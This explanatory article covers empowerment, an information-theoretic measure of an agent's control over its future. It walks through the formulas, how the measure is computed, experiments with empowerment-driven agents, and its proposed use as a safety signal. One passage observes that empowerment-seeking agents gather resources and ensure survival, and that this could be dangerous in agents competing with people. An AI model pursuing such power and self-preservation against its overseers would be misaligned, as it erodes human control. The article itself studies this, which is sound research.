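# Empowerment as a Motive for AI Agents and as a Measure of Retained Control

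## What is empowerment, and how is it calculated?

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory, measured in bits, that describes how far an agent's actions can determine what the agent later observes. An agent is anything that senses and acts: an animal, a robot, a computer program. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car with a full tank, which has higher empowerment than one with an empty tank because it can bring about more outcomes. The inventors of empowerment wanted a motive for agents that have no goal set from outside. Other researchers have since proposed it as a safety signal, on the reasoning that an agent that loses options also loses empowerment.

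Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, introduced the idea in 2005. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, they complained that designers of adaptive systems had to write a new utility function (a rule that scores situations) for every task and then adjust it by hand. They wanted one function that would work for any body in any surroundings. In their second paper that year, *Empowerment*, they argued that specific things living creatures pursue, such as sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, all bring more options. They summed up the motive as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." The board game Othello has a similar notion, "mobility", which is the number of moves open to a player. Counting actions doesn't work as a general measure, though, because two actions may have the same result and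 one action may have different results on different occasions. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication over noisy lines, handles both problems.

### The loop of action and observation

At each time step in the model, the agent receives an observation through its sensors and performs an action. The action changes the state of the world, and the new state produces the next observation, perhaps with some randomness. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, draw this perception-action loop as a chain of arrows from sensor to action to world and back to sensor.

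Empowerment is calculated by treating part of the loop as a communication channel, which runs from the agent's actions, through the world, and back to its sensors. The agent's next few actions are the message sent, and a later observation is the message received. Empowerment measures how much of the message can get through.

Empowerment counts only influence that the agent can detect through its own sensors. Suppose a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect of the firing, directly or indirectly, then under Klyubin and colleagues' definition the patient has no control over the neuron.

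### Mutual information, capacity and the formula

Suppose an agent picks an action A and later receives an observation O. Before O arrives there is some uncertainty about it, and the standard measure of uncertainty is entropy:

$$H(O) = -\sum_o p(o)\,\log_2 p(o)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits, and a certainty has none. Someone who knows which action the agent took will usually be less uncertain about O. Write H(O | A) for the uncertainty that remains on average. The difference is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about the other:

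$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A)$$

The first term is large when the agent's futures vary, and the second is small when each action has a predictable result. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this split to explain why rewarding an agent for mutual information favours states from which it can reach many different futures and penalises actions with unpredictable outcomes.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always does the same thing sends no information, however free it may be to do otherwise. To measure what the agent could do, one takes the largest mutual information obtainable over all ways of choosing the input, which engineers call the channel capacity. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the observation that follows them, starting from a given state s:

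$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n\,;\,O_n \mid s)$$

Here p(a₁,…,aₙ) is a probability distribution over whole action sequences, and n is the horizon, the number of steps ahead considered. One can also calculate a single value for an agent without distinguishing its states, but *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a 2025 primer, points out that an agent needs to compare states if it is to use empowerment to choose its actions.

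Empowerment has to be calculated from the effects of actions, because correlations can mislead. If a person carries an umbrella on cloudy mornings, the mutual information between umbrellas and rain is well above zero, even though the umbrella has no influence on the weather. So the definition treats actions as set by an independent source of randomness, which breaks any link between the umbrella and the clouds. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, which is the body and what it could do.

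### Moves on a grid

The 2005 work used a grid of square cells. The agent can step in any of four directions or stay put, and it senses which cell it occupies. The world is deterministic, so the action sequence fixes the final cell and H(O | A) is zero. Empowerment is then the maximum of H(O), which occurs when every reachable cell is equally likely. In a deterministic world, therefore, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes.

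With one step the agent can reach 5 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. With two steps it has 5 × 5 = 25 action sequences but can reach only 13 cells, because many sequences end in the same place. Five of them return the agent to its starting cell (staying put twice, or stepping out and back in any of the four directions). If the agent picked all 25 sequences equally often, it would end up in its starting cell a fifth of the time, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. If it instead picked the redundant sequences less often, so that it was equally likely to end up in each of the 13 cells, the mutual information would reach its maximum of log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits, which is the two-step empowerment.

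When the agent is in a corner, with walls on two sides, a step into a wall leaves it where it was. Its 25 sequences lead to only 6 cells, so its empowerment falls to log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. If its motor breaks, all 25 sequences lead to the same cell and its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. Klyubin and colleagues suggest handling death in the same way. Once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment drops to zero without anyone having to write a penalty for dying.

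Empowerment depends heavily on the horizon. In the open, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so five steps give 61 cells and 5.93 bits. An agent three cells from a long wall has the same two-step empowerment as one in the open, because the wall is too far away to block it, but its five-step empowerment is lower. A hazard beyond the horizon has no effect on the calculated empowerment.

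Empowerment also depends on the choice of sensor. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on the grid and computed five-step empowerment around it. When the box could not move, empowerment near it fell to as low as 5.86 bits, because the box blocked some paths. When the agent could push the box, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the box's final position now distinguished outcomes that had looked the same. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), which covers continuous worlds, makes this choice explicit with a matrix labelled "sensor" that selects which components of the future state the agent seeks to control.

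### Adding noise

Chance changes the calculation, because counting outcomes is no longer enough. Take an agent with two buttons and two lamps, where the left button should light the left lamp and the right button the right one. If the wiring is perfect, the agent has 1 bit. Suppose the wrong lamp lights 10% of the time. By symmetry the best the agent can do is to press each button half the time, which makes H(O) equal to 1 bit. Given the button, the uncertainty about the lamp is

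$$H(O \mid A) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

and the empowerment is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Both lamps are still within reach, and yet an error rate of one in ten has removed nearly half of the agent's influence. At an error rate of 50% the lamp says nothing about the button, and empowerment is 0.

An error rate of 100% brings empowerment back to 1 bit. The buttons are then perfectly reversed, and a reversed control is as reliable as a normal one for anyone who knows about the reversal.

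An agent's empowerment can thus be zero for two reasons, which are compared in Capdepuy's (2010) doctoral thesis from the Hertfordshire group, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*. Either every action leads to the same result, as with the broken motor, or the result is random whatever the agent does, as with the lamps at 50%. In the random case, the agent sees plenty of variety but causes none of it.

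### Scoring a state and choosing an action

The maximisation in the formula finds a best distribution over action sequences. An agent with empowerment as its motive uses this distribution to compute a score for each state it could enter next, then takes the action that leads to the highest score, or to the highest average score if the result is uncertain. It does not choose its actions by sampling from the distribution. On the open grid, that would take the agent to each of 13 cells equally often, so it would wander at random.

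Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, explain the difference with a cliff. On the grid, an agent at the edge would have five moves, one of which takes it over. Each move leads to a distinguishable outcome, so the edge scores log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. A wall in place of the drop would leave four outcomes and 2 bits, so being able to jump raises the agent's empowerment. If the fall would wreck the agent, the bottom scores 0, and an agent comparing the states it could enter next will always find a better one. It therefore stays at the top and keeps the option of jumping. Salge and Polani add that the agent needs a correct model of what happens when it steps off, and that an agent with noisy movements will keep slightly back from the edge because it might go over by accident.

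*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calculates the empowerment of a human working alongside a robot, and makes the same point about the human's side of the formula. It calls the maximising behaviour "a device for scoring the state" and does not offer it as a prediction of what the person will do.

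Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) regard the separation as a nuisance. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, they note that standard controllers calculate empowerment from imagined actions centred on doing nothing, then carry out different actions. Their alternative centres the imagined actions on the sequence the machine plans to carry out. The score then depends on both the state and the plan, which suits robot control but departs from the original definition, where it depended on the state alone.

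### Potential and effective empowerment

The quantity defined so far is potential empowerment, the maximum influence available from a state whether or not the agent uses it. Effective empowerment is the influence an agent's actual behaviour has on its future. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hiker at a summit with trails on all sides. The hiker has high potential empowerment and makes it effective by descending one trail or another.

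Potential and effective empowerment can differ greatly. An agent in the middle of the open grid that always walks north has a potential empowerment of 3.70 bits over two steps, but its effective empowerment is 0 because its actions never vary and so carry no information. For the same channel and horizon, effective empowerment cannot exceed potential empowerment, because potential empowerment is the maximum over all possible behaviours, including the agent's actual one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this inequality in their proofs. Estimating an agent's influence only by watching it can be misleading, since an agent with low effective empowerment may still have every option open.

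### Open-loop and closed-loop empowerment

In the original, open-loop definition, the agent fixes its whole action sequence in advance and carries it out without using new observations. The closed-loop version lets the agent follow a reactive policy, in which later actions depend on what it has observed since it started.

In the lamp example, suppose a coin toss just before the agent presses a button decides whether the wiring is normal or reversed, and the agent can see the result. The only later observation that counts is which lamp lights. An agent that must choose a button before the toss has no influence over the outcome, so its open-loop empowerment is 0. An agent that can see the wiring before choosing can light either lamp, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

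Feedback complicates the mathematics, because the agent's actions now reflect its earlier observations and part of the correlation between the two runs from the world to the agent. Ordinary mutual information would count that part as influence. Capdepuy therefore brought in directed information, a quantity that the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, which counts only what flows from actions to later observations:

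$$I(A^n \to O^n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_t\,;\,O_t \mid O_1,\dots,O_{t-1})$$

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the newest observation, beyond what earlier observations already revealed. Abel and colleagues take this as the proper starting point for a general theory. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment, because a fixed sequence of actions is just a policy that ignores observations. In a fully predictable world the two are equal, since there is nothing unexpected to react to. Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that the difference would be small in most scenarios and not worth the extra computation, and most of the work they surveyed used the open-loop version. Their guess looks safest for simple grid worlds and weaker for agents whose competence lies mainly in responding to events.

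### The agent's estimate and the true value

An agent must calculate its empowerment from its own model of the world, but the true value depends on its actual body and surroundings. Salge and colleagues warn that a poor model will skew the agent's estimate. For example, a robot that has not detected a failure in its motor may still compute 3.70 bits for a state in which its true empowerment is zero.

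Not knowing the current state can only lower an agent's calculated empowerment or leave it unchanged, whereas a false model can raise or lower it. Capdepuy illustrates the effect of not knowing the state with a world of three tiles in a row, where the agent can move left, move right or stay. At either end it can reach two tiles and has 1 bit of empowerment; in the middle it can reach all three and has 1.58 bits. If the agent is equally likely to be at either end and doesn't know which, "left" means staying at the left end or arriving in the middle, with even odds. The other two actions also each lead to one of two tiles with even odds. The capacity is then 0.58 bits, although the agent would have 1 bit at either end if it knew where it was.

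### How to compute the number

For a small world without chance the procedure is to follow every action sequence, count the distinct observations at the end, and take the logarithm. When chance plays a part, the standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published separately in 1972. It needs a table giving the probability of each later observation after each action sequence, and it searches for the distribution over sequences that attains the capacity:

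1. Give every sequence the same probability. Other starting points work too, provided that no probability is zero, because the algorithm cannot revive a zero.
2. Work out how likely each later observation is overall, given those probabilities.
3. Score each sequence by how far its own results depart from that overall picture: $d(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a)\log_2 \frac{p(o \mid a)}{p(o)}$.
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
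5. Average the scores under the new probabilities to get an estimate of empowerment, and repeat from step 2 until the estimate settles.

For example, suppose an agent has one action that always takes it left, one that always takes it right, and a third that tosses a coin between the two. The reliable actions each score 1 bit. The coin toss scores 0 because it leads left and right in the same proportions as the overall mix of actions. Each round therefore doubles the weight of the reliable actions relative to the coin toss.

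| Round | Left | Right | Coin toss | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.059 | 0.941 |

The estimate climbs towards the true value of 1 bit, and the probability of the useless action falls towards zero. In any such calculation, the average score is never above the capacity and the highest single score is never below it, so the error is at most the gap between them. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (2022) confirms that the algorithm has a stopping rule of this kind, which guarantees any accuracy the user chooses. Speed is rarely a problem either. *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (2024) proves that the algorithm comes within any fixed distance of the capacity exponentially fast.

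The table becomes too large as the horizon grows. The number of action sequences is the number of actions raised to the power of the horizon (*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, 2026). With five actions, there are 25 sequences over two steps and nearly ten million over ten.

Continuous worlds, in which a robot arm can take up any angle, raise a further problem. An agent with perfect sensors could encode a message of any length in the decimal places of its position, and its empowerment would be infinite. Researchers therefore add some noise to the final observation. They then commonly approximate the world near the current state as linear, so that a small change in the actions produces a proportional change in the outcome. Chung and colleagues set out the usual calculation. A matrix records how strongly each action in the sequence shifts each part of the final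 state, and a procedure called water-filling divides a limited budget of action among the directions in which it has most effect. For a single direction the answer is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\text{variance due to actions}}{\text{variance due to noise}}\right)$$

so that actions which spread the outcome 15 times as widely as the noise, in variance, give 2 bits. The assumed noise thus sets the scale, and two such figures are comparable only if they rest on the same assumption.

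For larger problems, such as robots that see through cameras, researchers train a neural network to carry out a set of distinguishable behaviours, or "skills", and estimate how much information the choice of skill carries into the future. One way is to train a second network to predict, from a later observation, which skill the agent was following. A choice among eight equally likely skills contains 3 bits of information, so if the second network's average error (measured logarithmically, as in information theory) is 1 bit, the later observation carries at least 2 bits about the skill. Ji and colleagues define potential empowerment as the maximum of this information over all such sets of skills, so the true value for any one set is a lower bound on potential empowerment. They know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at this scale. A high lower bound is good evidence that the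 agent has many options, but a low one may mean either that it has few or that the training failed to find them.

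## How does an agent behave when its only motive is its own empowerment?

The rule described above, always moving to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment, is called greedy. The agent can instead treat empowerment as a reward that it collects in every state it visits, and learn to earn a high total over time. Reinforcement learning, the standard way to train an agent by trial and error, does this for any reward.

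The two rules can lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent is in a small room where its empowerment is 3 bits, and the only way into a larger room, where its empowerment would be 5 bits, is through a doorway where it would be 2. A greedy agent never leaves, because the first step lowers its empowerment. An agent that adds up rewards may leave. If each step counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, the total for staying is 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. The total for spending one step in the doorway and the rest in the larger room is 2 + 0.9 × 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 47, so the agent goes through. It would stay only if each step counted for less than a third as much as the one before.

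*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) describes both rules and uses the greedy one because it is simpler. The paper notes that the greedy rule ignores an action's effects beyond the horizon. The other early experiments also used a greedy rule.

### Balancing without a reward

Klyubin and colleagues worked mostly with grids. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) extended the empowerment calculation to continuous motion and tried it on three simulated machines used as benchmarks in control engineering. They left out the reward a designer would normally write for reaching a target position.

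The first machine was a pendulum, a pole attached to a motor too weak to lift it in a single turn. The pole had to swing back and forth to gather energy before it could reach the top. The agent looked three steps ahead and always moved to the state with the highest empowerment. It swung the pole up and kept it balanced, following nearly the same path as a controller computed specifically to get the pole upright as fast as possible. The upright position has high empowerment because gravity amplifies small pushes there, so even a weak motor can determine which way the pole falls and bring about very different futures.

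The second was a bicycle moving at constant speed, which falls once it leans more than 12 degrees. After a fall, no action has any effect, so empowerment is zero. The agent could shift the rider's weight or turn the handlebars. It kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. In many of the failures, the bicycle was already tipping so fast that no rider could have saved it.

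The hardest case was the acrobot, a two-part robot that resembles a gymnast on a high bar and has a motor only at the hips. It swung up into a handstand and stayed there. The agent had some help in this case, because its actions included a balancing action, taken from a conventional controller, that works only very close to the handstand.

These agents had no reward, but the researchers' choices still shaped the result. For each machine, Jung and colleagues looked informally for the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect, and they set the noise by trial and error. Too little noise makes the agent count every outcome as distinct, so nearly all states get the maximum score, while too much prevents it from telling the results of its actions apart. The three tasks also favoured empowerment, because success in each means staying in a condition where actions still have effects. Jung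 and colleagues say they expect empowerment to suit such problems especially well.

Their taxi example is less obviously favourable. A taxi moves on a grid of 25 cells, where a passenger waits at one of four marked places and wants to go to another. Three-step empowerment was, as expected, low in the corners and high in the middle. It also rose around the waiting passenger and, after pickup, around the destination, because picking up or dropping off a passenger gives the taxi an extra way to change the world. A designer would have chosen the same places as subgoals for the taxi's job. But Jung and colleagues only calculated scores here and did not show a taxi delivering anyone.

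### Rebuilding a block world

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) gave an agent a world it could alter, loosely based on the computer game Minecraft. The world was 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high, with earth in the lowest five layers. The agent could move, pick up a neighbouring block, put it down elsewhere or destroy it. With 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps, there are about 15 quadrillion action sequences, so the agent tried 1,000 random ones and counted the different places where it ended up.

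Salge and colleagues ran the same program in three bodies for 1,000 turns each:

- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the earth to build staircases, which opened up the higher levels.
- An agent that could not climb usually stayed where it was. Digging would have trapped it in a hole. Like the agent at the cliff edge, it kept the option of going down and did not use it.
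- An agent that could fly dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, which for it were only obstacles.

Salge and colleagues also calculated how much empowerment each body would have in the worlds the others had built. The climber and the flyer each had more in the world it had built. The structures therefore suited a particular body, and an observer could have guessed from them how the builder moved.

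In another experiment, a stream of lava cut the world in two, and any agent next to lava died. The agent typically took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed within 50 turns. It had no programmed penalty for dying or goal of reaching the other side. The greedy rule was enough because each stage raised the score. Holding a block made more places reachable within 15 steps, and placing it over the lava made still more reachable. The agent might have failed to build the bridge if a necessary stage had lowered the score, as the doorway did in the example above.

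Random sampling helped with such traps. The estimates varied from turn to turn, so an agent whose every move looked slightly worse than staying put would sometimes move anyway. Sampling also led to different outcomes from the same starting world. When lava spread across the world from one corner, the agent ended up on an island, in underground tunnels, or behind a dam and trench, depending on the run.

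All of these agents had a perfect model of the block world and could simulate any sequence of actions before acting. Salge and colleagues assumed this so they could study what empowerment does once an agent knows how its world works.

### Learning from pixels

Mohamed and Rezende, at Google DeepMind, wanted an agent that could learn about its world from images. Listing every possible state is hopeless in that setting. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels can take 2⁴⁰⁰ different forms. They trained one neural network to propose action sequences and another to look at the situation before and after and guess which sequence the agent had carried out. If q(A | s, s′) is the probability that the guessing network gives to the true sequence A, then

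$$I(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A \mid s, s')\right]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the actions before anyone sees the result. The second is zero or negative, and it falls as the guesses get worse. A poor guesser therefore makes the estimate too low on average, and a perfect one makes it exact. Such methods are called variational because they replace an unknown probability with an adjustable approximation and then improve it.

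In small rooms where Mohamed and Rezende could also compute empowerment exactly, their estimates closely matched the exact values, with the highest scores in the same places. They then tested the agent in worlds that change. In a maze filling with lava, the agent walled itself into a corridor. In a pair of rooms with a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, then highest near the door. In a simulation with a predator, the agent learned to keep away. These experiments showed that an agent could learn from images, but because the horizon was five steps, they did not show that it could prepare for anything far off.

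### Gathering options and spending them

For the next decade, attempts to train agents to maximise empowerment worked mainly in simple settings. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, obtained such behaviour in much larger worlds by estimating empowerment from learned skills. Their method, SEE (short for "Skills Estimate Empowerment"), rests on two inequalities:

$$\text{average classifier score} \;\le\; I(Z;S_+ \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

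Here Z is the skill, S₊ is a later state, and the classifier is the network that predicts the skill from that state. The left-hand inequality holds because classifier errors only lower the score, as in Mohamed and Rezende's bound. The right-hand inequality holds because any single set of skills gives a lower bound on potential empowerment. The skills are closed-loop, and the later state is taken a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely, rather than at a fixed horizon.

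Learning skills does not by itself make an agent seek empowerment, because it could learn many skills in a poor position and never look for a better one. Ji and colleagues therefore trained two policies together. A gathering policy controls the agent for the first 100 steps of an episode. The agent then picks a skill at random and follows it for the remaining steps (300 in the robot worlds and up to 900 in the game described below). The gathering policy earns a high reward in states from which the skills, on average, lead to clearly different results. The agent practices the skills in the places that the gathering policy reaches. Ji and colleagues describe this as accruing power and then spending it. When they trained the two policies from the same starting state without the switch, the gathering policy no longer reached good positions reliably.

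They used three robot settings and a game:

| World | What the empowerment score covers | Where the gathering policy goes | What the skills do from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: a walking robot in a walled arena with a ball | All 42 features of robot and ball | The centre of the arena | Walk off in different directions |
| AntSoccer: the same arena | The ball's position | The ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
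| BuilderBench: a gripper and three cubes | The cubes' positions | Behind the cubes | Knock them in different directions |
| Crafter: a survival game | The agent's inventory | Towards materials and tools | Build, mine and make more tools |

The same robot in the same arena either ignores the ball or seeks it out, depending on which variables count toward its empowerment (second column).

Ji and colleagues compared SEE in the robot worlds with Mohamed and Rezende's method and with LatentGCE, a 2021 method that learns a simplified model of the world in which capacity is easy to calculate. In Ant, the agents trained by the older methods barely moved. In AntSoccer, they did not reach the ball consistently, and LatentGCE's agent sometimes kicked it into a corner, where it could do the least with the ball. These results come from five training runs each for SEE and LatentGCE and three for Mohamed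 and Rezende's method. Neither older method had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions, which could explain some of the gap. However, those versions reproduced earlier findings on a pendulum and a ball in a box.

Crafter is a simplified relative of Minecraft in which the player collects materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights. It has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. The SEE agent received no reward for any of them, yet it unlocked 7 to 8 per episode after a billion steps of training. The best earlier result for an agent exploring without external rewards was about 5.5 after the same amount of training. SEE's figure is an average over five runs, each tested in 128 random worlds, so it is the best supported of the Crafter results. The comparison is not quite even, because SEE also copied game states and tried out extra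 skills from them, which added 0.9 simulated steps for every step in the official count.

Achievements are also an imperfect sign of empowerment. The score is a lower bound on empowerment only if the skills' reward includes a correction. This correction discourages exploration, so Ji and colleagues phased it in during training. When they left it out, the agent reached more than 9 achievements, but its score was no longer a lower bound. In Ant, by contrast, one variant of the method learned to recognise skills from tiny movements, and its score rose while the robot did little of interest. Researchers therefore need to check a high estimate from a trained network against what the agent can visibly do.

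Ji and colleagues were most interested in resource gathering, shelter building and survival. The agent collected wood and saplings and made a crafting table, which it used to make further tools. Early in training it learned to surround itself with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. It also dodged and killed zombies and skeletons. These examples come from a single training run, though for building the researchers add selected episodes from the other four runs. The achievement counts indirectly support the gathering and toolmaking, since an agent could hardly reach 7 or 8 achievements without them. The evidence for shelter and survival is a set of chosen examples, which show that the behaviour can occur but not how often.

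These behaviors are unsurprising in theory, because materials make more outcomes possible and a dead agent has no empowerment. For the same reason, resource gathering could be dangerous in an agent that competes with people. The drive to survive doesn't explain all of the behavior, though. When Ji and colleagues rewarded an agent only for staying alive, it learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

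### Curiosity and maximum occupancy

Empowerment is one of several motives that need no external goal. Curiosity is the best known, and a common version rewards the agent when its predictions are wrong. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* expresses this version and empowerment in the same terms. Prediction error corresponds to H(S′ | s, a), the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known. Empowerment subtracts that quantity from the variety of next states.

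Suppose a room contains a screen that shows one of eight patterns at random and a dial with eight settings, and that two agents already know how the dial works. For a curious agent, the screen is worth 3 bits at every step and the dial is worth nothing. For an agent seeking empowerment, these values are reversed. Either agent can get stuck, because the curious one may keep watching noise and the other may stay beside something easy to control, which the article calls "camping on a toy". The article also points out that an agent able to repaint an image pixel by pixel would have no reason to draw anything recognisable, since random-looking patterns are just as controllable and far more numerous.

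As one remedy, the article proposes making energy scarce. If a tired agent's actions become unreliable, its empowerment falls, and it has to leave the toy to find food.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* describes an experiment with scarce energy, although its main interest is a different motive. An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle tries to keep its future path as varied as possible. In the version used there, the value of a state is

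$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t H(A \mid s_t)\right]$$

where H(A | s_t) measures how unpredictable the agent's own choice is at step t, and γ makes later steps count for less. Empowerment measures the variety an agent could bring about, whereas this principle rewards the agent for actually behaving in varied ways. The agent that always walks north on an open grid has plenty of potential empowerment, but it would earn nothing here. The two motives agree about death, which ends all variety.

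The experiment used a grid of 25 cells with food sources in two opposite corners. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and an agent had to be at a source to see whether it had food. Each step used one unit of energy, a meal restored 15, and an agent with none left could not move. The maximum-occupancy agent travelled back and forth between the sources, making 13.3 trips per thousand steps, and headed more directly for food when its energy was low. Even though energy was scarce, the empowerment agent went to one source and explored only the area around it, because the best place for it to stay was beside the food.

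This result may be due more to the agents' horizons than to their motives. The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead, and the food sources were eight steps apart, so from one source it could not take the other into account. The maximum-occupancy agent looked roughly 100 steps ahead. The researchers ruled out a ten-step horizon for empowerment because it required too much computation, which is a practical disadvantage of calculating empowerment exactly. One of them, Rubén Moreno-Bote, also helped to develop the maximum occupancy principle. A fairer test would give both agents the same horizon, perhaps by estimating empowerment from skills as Ji and colleagues do.

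### Do people explore this way?

Some psychologists have suggested that empowerment helps to explain how children explore. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had children, adults and trained agents play Crafter, and compared their progress with entropy, information gain and empowerment. Human performance correlated consistently and positively with entropy and empowerment. In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. This fits the idea that people seek empowerment, but it is weak evidence about their motives, because a player who collects tools for any reason ends up with more options. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2026) report that when children and adults intervene to find out what causes what, they are sensitive both to how controllable the effects are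 and to how much they vary, which are the two properties that mutual information combines.

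## Why might an agent's empowerment show that control has been retained?

Agents that seek empowerment tend to stay alive, mobile and close to useful objects. To use empowerment as a safety signal, we also need high empowerment to be evidence of retained control, meaning the continued ability to change what happens next. Four arguments support this link, but they all concern the agent's control, and conclusions about people's control need further premises.

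### Options as preparation

Salge and colleagues begin their introduction to the field by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, and they wouldn't decide by imagining their whole lives with and without the corkscrew. They would also rather be rich than poor and free than imprisoned. Salge and colleagues think all these preferences come from the value of being prepared. Pain makes an animal move away from fire without calculating its risk of death, and a liking for options might similarly guide an agent towards success at goals it does not have yet.

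The argument assumes that the agent doesn't know its future goals, that having more outcomes within reach prepares it better for them, and that being prepared leads to success. Experiments in small worlds offer some support. Klyubin and colleagues found that in a maze of 100 cells, the cells with the highest ten-step empowerment were roughly those with the shortest average distance to all the others, which is where an agent should wait if it could be sent anywhere. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues put an agent in a grid where a key opened up extra cells. The agent fetched the key, then carried it to the middle of the room.

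The step from options to readiness is the weakest. A corkscrew is worth owning because corked bottles are common, but a tool for opening a bottle that nobody makes would add just as much to an agent's empowerment, provided the agent could perceive the results of using it. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that research has not conclusively supported their hypotheses about empowerment, and that an agent maximising it will not seek out a goal state where empowerment is low. A cleaning robot, for example, may have to finish its job in a charging dock in a corner, where it has few options.

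### A lower bound on average reward

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, turned the idea of preparedness into a theorem. In their setting, a robot helps a person whose goal it does not know by trying to raise the person's effective empowerment, 𝓔. The theorem relates this to J, the reward the person collects on average over all the goals they might have:

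$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

Here e is about 2.718 and β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones. If the inequality holds, a person with high effective empowerment must also be doing well on average. It rests on these assumptions:

- Rewards are uniform. Every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states of the world is equally likely.
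- The person can reach any state, given enough time.
- The person is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the person.
- The horizon is very long.

The proof has four steps, with information measured in natural logarithms:

1. Look so far ahead that the effect of any single action has faded. An action A can then be informative about the distant state S₊ only because the person's goal R shapes both. Information cannot grow as it passes along a chain (the data-processing inequality), so I(A; S₊) ≤ I(A; R).
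2. Rewrite I(A; R) as H(A) − H(A | R). With k possible action sequences, H(A) is at most log k.
3. Limit how predictable the goal can make the person. If all values of Q lie between 0 and 1, then H(A | R) is at least log k − (β/e)².
4. Replace the largest possible value, 1, with the average reward J. This gives 𝓔 ≤ (βJ/e)², and the theorem follows by taking square roots.

The printed proof has a gap at step 4, because the average reward is smaller than the maximum that step 3 allows for. Suppose the person chooses once among ten options whose values add up to one, with every way of dividing that total equally likely, and β is 1. The choice carries more than 0.004 nats of information about the goal (a nat is 1.44 bits), but the inequality in step 4 allows only about 0.0016.

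Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, restate the theorem for a single language-model agent, with the agent in the person's place. Their version of J includes a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, which removes the conflict in the ten-option example but means the theorem is no longer about reward alone.

Step 1 is a bigger problem for anyone interested in control. It applies only to worlds where the effects of every action eventually fade, so it excludes irreversible mistakes. The information that remains after so long also reflects a correlation produced by a common cause, so it does not measure the action's effects.

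Ji and colleagues prove a different bound that avoids these problems. An agent learns a set of skills, then finds out the reward and picks the best skill for it. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The agent's average reward is at least about half the mutual information between skill and future state, in nats. The bound holds for any horizon in a world with a finite number of states.

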